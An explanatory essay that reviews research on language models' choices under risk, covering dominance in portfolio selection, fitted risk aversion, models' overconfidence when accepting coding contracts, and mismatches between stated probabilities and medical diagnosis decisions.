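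At one point the paper describes this as respect for stochastic dominance, but an option can have a higher mean and a lower spread than another without stochastically dominating it. A sure payoff of 4 has a higher mean and a lower spread than a 10% chance of 20, yet only the gamble can help someone who must repay 20 tomorrow. Conversely, a coin toss between 4 and 20 statewise dominates a sure 4 but has a larger spread, so comparing means and spreads does not show which is better.

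If returns are normally distributed, a portfolio with a higher mean and a strictly lower spread than another never stochastically dominates it, because the wider spread always gives a better chance of an extremely high return. The lower-spread portfolio does dominate in the second-order sense, so every risk-averse investor should prefer it. The prompts did not give the distribution of returns, so the models could not have checked for stochastic dominance. They passed a test of simple dominance with two listed features.

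This matters for any comparison with people, who do badly when stochastic dominance is hard to see. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his colleagues studied choices like this one in the late 1990s:

- F pays $96 with probability 0.90, $14 with probability 0.05 and $12 with probability 0.05.
- G pays $96 with probability 0.85, $90 with probability 0.05 and $12 with probability 0.10.

F stochastically dominates G because it has a higher chance of paying $96, a higher chance of paying at least $14, and the same chance of reaching every other payoff level. Yet about 70% of the students in these experiments chose G, perhaps because two of its three payoffs are large, while two of F's are small.

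Most people choose F when the same gambles are written in matching lines:

| Probability | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | $96 | $96 | $14 | $12 |
| G | $96 | $90 | $12 | $12 |

F now matches or beats G in every column, as D did against A on the wheel of fortune in the first section. The choice would also be easy in the format that Buchanan and Foster used, because F is better on both listed features, with a mean of $87.70 against $87.30 and a standard deviation of about $24.90 against $25.13. The models' perfect score therefore doesn't show that they detect dominance better than people do. A fair comparison would give the models the gambles in the form that misled the students.

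### Choices that dominance leaves open

An expected-utility maximiser evaluates each option separately, so adding a third option that it would never choose should not affect how it compares the other two. Under minimax regret, a new option can change the choice between existing ones, but only if it would be the best option in some circumstances. Yet adding a worse portfolio changed how strongly every model tested favoured one of the original two.

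The independence score is 2/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the logarithm of the odds. A score of 0.5, about what the two Claude models got, means the odds change by a factor of three, which is enough to turn a 60% chance of choosing a portfolio into 82% or 33%. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means a factor of about 15. Sampling error probably lowers the scores of the models that Buchanan and Foster could test only by asking questions repeatedly, but it can't explain the low scores of the open-weight models, whose logits they read exactly.

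These changes rarely reverse a strong preference, so transitivity remained high. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the worst, with a cycle in about 14% of the cases that could produce one. In principle, someone could use those cycles as a money pump.

To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted a utility function of the form x − βx² to each model's choices, where x is the return in percent. For a portfolio with mean μ and standard deviation σ, expected utility is then

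μ − β(μ² + σ²).

A positive β means that the model is risk-averse. All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 for the Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral. Suppose the choice is between a return of 8% with a standard deviation of 15% and a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. The second option's mean is higher by 4 and its term in brackets is higher by 755, so it has the higher expected utility only if β is below 4/755, or about 0.0053. Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 would choose the second option, while GPT-4o and Ministral would choose the first. If users ask for a recommendation without describing their own attitude to risk, the answer therefore depends on which model they ask.

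The recommendation also depends on the wording. When the prompt presented the same information more compactly, Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is almost risk-neutral, so the model would switch to the second portfolio in this example. Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. A change of format can remove most of a model's risk attitude, so it is hard to call that attitude innate.

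In a test of four models, asking for an explanation before the choice increased the effect of an option's position in all four and reversed its direction in one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the odds of choosing the first of two equally good portfolios rose from about 1.2:1 to about 14:1.

The fit also includes a scale, κ, which converts a difference in expected utility into a difference in logits. The monotonicity score has a weakness, which is that it counts a success even if the model only slightly favours the better portfolio. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 both score 1.000, although κ is 0.039 for Llama and 1.48 for Gemma. If one portfolio has a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%, and the other has 5% with 30%, the difference in expected utility for Llama is about 10.5, so the logits differ by only 0.4. At a temperature of 1, Llama would pick the worse portfolio in about 40% of its valid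 answers, while Gemma would almost never pick it.

The fitted function is an approximation, and it would be dangerous to give it to an agent as its goal. The function x − βx² peaks at a return of 1/(2β) and then falls. With Ministral's β, the peak is at 44%, so an agent that maximised this function would choose a certain return of 44% over a certain return of 60%. The agent would choose a statewise dominated option while maximising expected utility, because its utility function doesn't always rise with money.

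Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk. The target values for β were 0.0001 and 0.0045, and the trained models had values of 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new portfolios. Buchanan and Foster state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors the targets fall just outside. The differences between the targets and the results are too small to matter in practice. The training also raised reflexivity above 0.98, though partly because it directly penalised the model for responding to position. Developers can therefore change these preferences, at least for choices that closely resemble the training examples.

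### Contracts for work the model might not be able to do

The portfolio prompts supplied every number the models needed, but an agent usually has to estimate the probabilities itself. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models contracts to write short computer programs. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one lost $1, and declining earned nothing. Each model went through 512 trials of nine offers and could see its earlier results. For every offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined.

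Barkan and colleagues tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before estimating its chances of success.

Dominance cannot settle these choices, because accepting is better if the model succeeds and declining is better if it fails. If the chance of success is p, accepting has an expected value of

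p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1,

so a risk-neutral agent should accept when p is above 50%.

Each model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. With perfect foresight, a model would earn 50 cents per offer, or $4.50 over nine offers. Every model overestimated its chance of success, and its average estimate stayed above 50% even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made about zero profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved greatly.

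Most models were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do, so the problem was often the level of their estimates rather than the ranking. Suppose a model gives itself a 90% chance on every task it can solve and 80% on every task it can't. Its ranking is perfect, but if it accepts everything above 50%, it accepts every task and earns nothing. Accepting only tasks above 85% would earn it the maximum. Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved in roughly this way. It became much more selective, although it got no better at distinguishing the tasks and its estimates fell only a little.

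To test whether the decisions were rational given the estimates, Barkan and colleagues looked for a cut-off above which a model accepted and below which it declined. They allowed a different cut-off for each level of profit so far. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all decisions. At the cut-off, the agent should be indifferent, so if u(w) is the utility of a total profit of w and p(w) is the cut-off,

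p(w) · u(w + 1) + [1 − p(w)] · u(w − 1) = u(w).

If the cut-off is 70% at a profit of zero, and u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) is about −2.33. The agent then dislikes losing a dollar more than twice as much as it likes gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense.

The paper concludes that the models made poor decisions because their estimates were poor, and that they used those estimates roughly as an expected-utility maximiser would. The result for GPT-4.1 fits this well, but the test of rationality is lenient. The formula produces a utility function that rises with profit for any cut-offs between 0 and 1, so finding such a function is no further evidence of rationality. A model that accepts everything also fits a very low cut-off perfectly. Each model gave its estimate and decision in the same reply, so it could have made one agree with the other.

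Working longer on a task did not reliably correct the models' estimates of their chance of success. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software problems and asked for a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that could reason at length were no better at predicting their success than those that could not.

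### Stated beliefs and medical decisions

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked language models for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. They tested GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. They used 200 cases for each of these four tasks and repeated the questions five times. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

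The main test does not require knowing the model's utility function. Suppose a model gives patients in two groups the same 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it in the first group and rules it out in the second. If the disease is in fact more common in the first group, the decisions contain information that the stated probability leaves out. This should not happen if the model acts on its stated beliefs, even with some randomness.

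It happened in all 16 combinations of model and task. Yamin and colleagues then measured how much better they could predict whether the patient was ill by using the decision as well as the stated probability, rather than the stated probability alone. On average, adding the decision reduced the squared error by 15% for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other three models, though the results for DeepSeek-R1 and the low-effort GPT-5 were also consistent with no improvement.

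A second test examined whether the models shifted towards actions that are better for a sick patient as their stated probability of illness rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Six others were consistent with a weaker version of this condition, and one, Llama on fever, violated it. The stated probabilities were therefore related to the decisions but did not fully account for them.

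A companion study, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), used the same models and kinds of diagnosis to infer how much weight each model gave to different errors. Suppose a false alarm loses 1 unit of utility, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5. If the chance of illness is p, the expected losses are 1 − p for diagnosing it, 4p for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. An agent that maximises expected utility should therefore rule the illness out below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues worked backwards from each model's decisions to the losses that best explained them, then counted how many decisions matched what an agent with those losses and the relevant probabilities should do.

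| Model | Using the costs the model reported | Using costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs, with its own estimate in the prompt | Inferred costs, with the true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

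The models' descriptions of their priorities predicted their decisions poorly. Inferred costs predicted the decisions better, but Yamin and colleagues had fitted those costs to the decisions. In some tasks the models deferred almost every time, which is easy to match by setting a low cost for deferral.

The fourth column has the most direct evidence on whether the models fail at the calculation. A model's own estimate adds no information about the patient, yet including it in the prompt raised GPT-5's consistency from 74.6% to 100% at high effort. The model could apply a consistent rule when the prompt contained a definite number, but it often didn't when it had to form an estimate and decide in one step. A user could therefore get more consistent decisions by first asking for a probability and then including it in the request for a decision.

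However, including probabilities in the prompts also changed the costs implied by the models' decisions. The models deferred less, as though deferring had become more costly. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much the decisions would improve if the true probabilities replaced the models' estimates and nothing else changed. These predictions had a slightly negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 when the predictions accounted for the changed costs.

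### How closely choices follow expected utility

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) proposes a graded measure, α, of how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility. Unlike sorting decisions into those that maximise expected utility and those that don't, α takes into account how large the mistakes are. The probability that an agent chooses an option is proportional to e^(α × EU), where EU is the option's expected utility. An agent with an α of 0 chooses at random, and as α grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best option. If two options have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, an agent with an α of 10 picks the better one 73% of the time, and an agent with an α of 50 picks it more than 99% of the time.

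Helzner applied this method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, having each model choose which insurance claims to investigate and which gambles on urns to take. Helzner varied the temperature setting and found evidence that it affected α in two of the four combinations of model and task. The experiment demonstrates the method and does not rank the two models by rationality.

In simulations with realistic amounts of data, choices under uncertainty were enough to estimate α well, but not to estimate the agent's beliefs and utilities separately, because many combinations of the two explain the same choices almost equally well. An agent that turns down a contract may strongly dislike losing money, or it may doubt that it will succeed. This limitation matters for interpreting the other experiments. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective without lowering its estimates much, Barkan and colleagues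 took this as a sign of risk aversion, but it could also mean that the model had learned from its failures to discount its stated estimates.

### Telling a model to look for dominance

None of the studies of portfolios, contracts and diagnoses tested whether a model decides better when told to discard dominated options first. Their results suggest that this instruction would make little difference to the portfolio choices, because every model already favoured the dominant portfolio. They also suggest that it would not help with the contracts, where neither accepting nor declining dominates and the models mainly needed better estimates.

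The instruction is more likely to help when dominance is present but hard to see, as in Birnbaum's gambles. A direct test could present such gambles in both formats, with and without the instruction, and include pairs where neither gamble dominates. These pairs matter because a model might apply the wrong criterion for dominance. A model that looked only for a higher mean and lower spread would reject the 10% chance of 20, even for a user who had to repay 20 tomorrow.

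A model may also respond to an instruction in an unintended way. When Yamin and colleagues told models the exact penalty for each kind of error, the penalties implied by the models' decisions usually moved towards the stated ones. But they moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of cases for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and in 25% with minimal effort.
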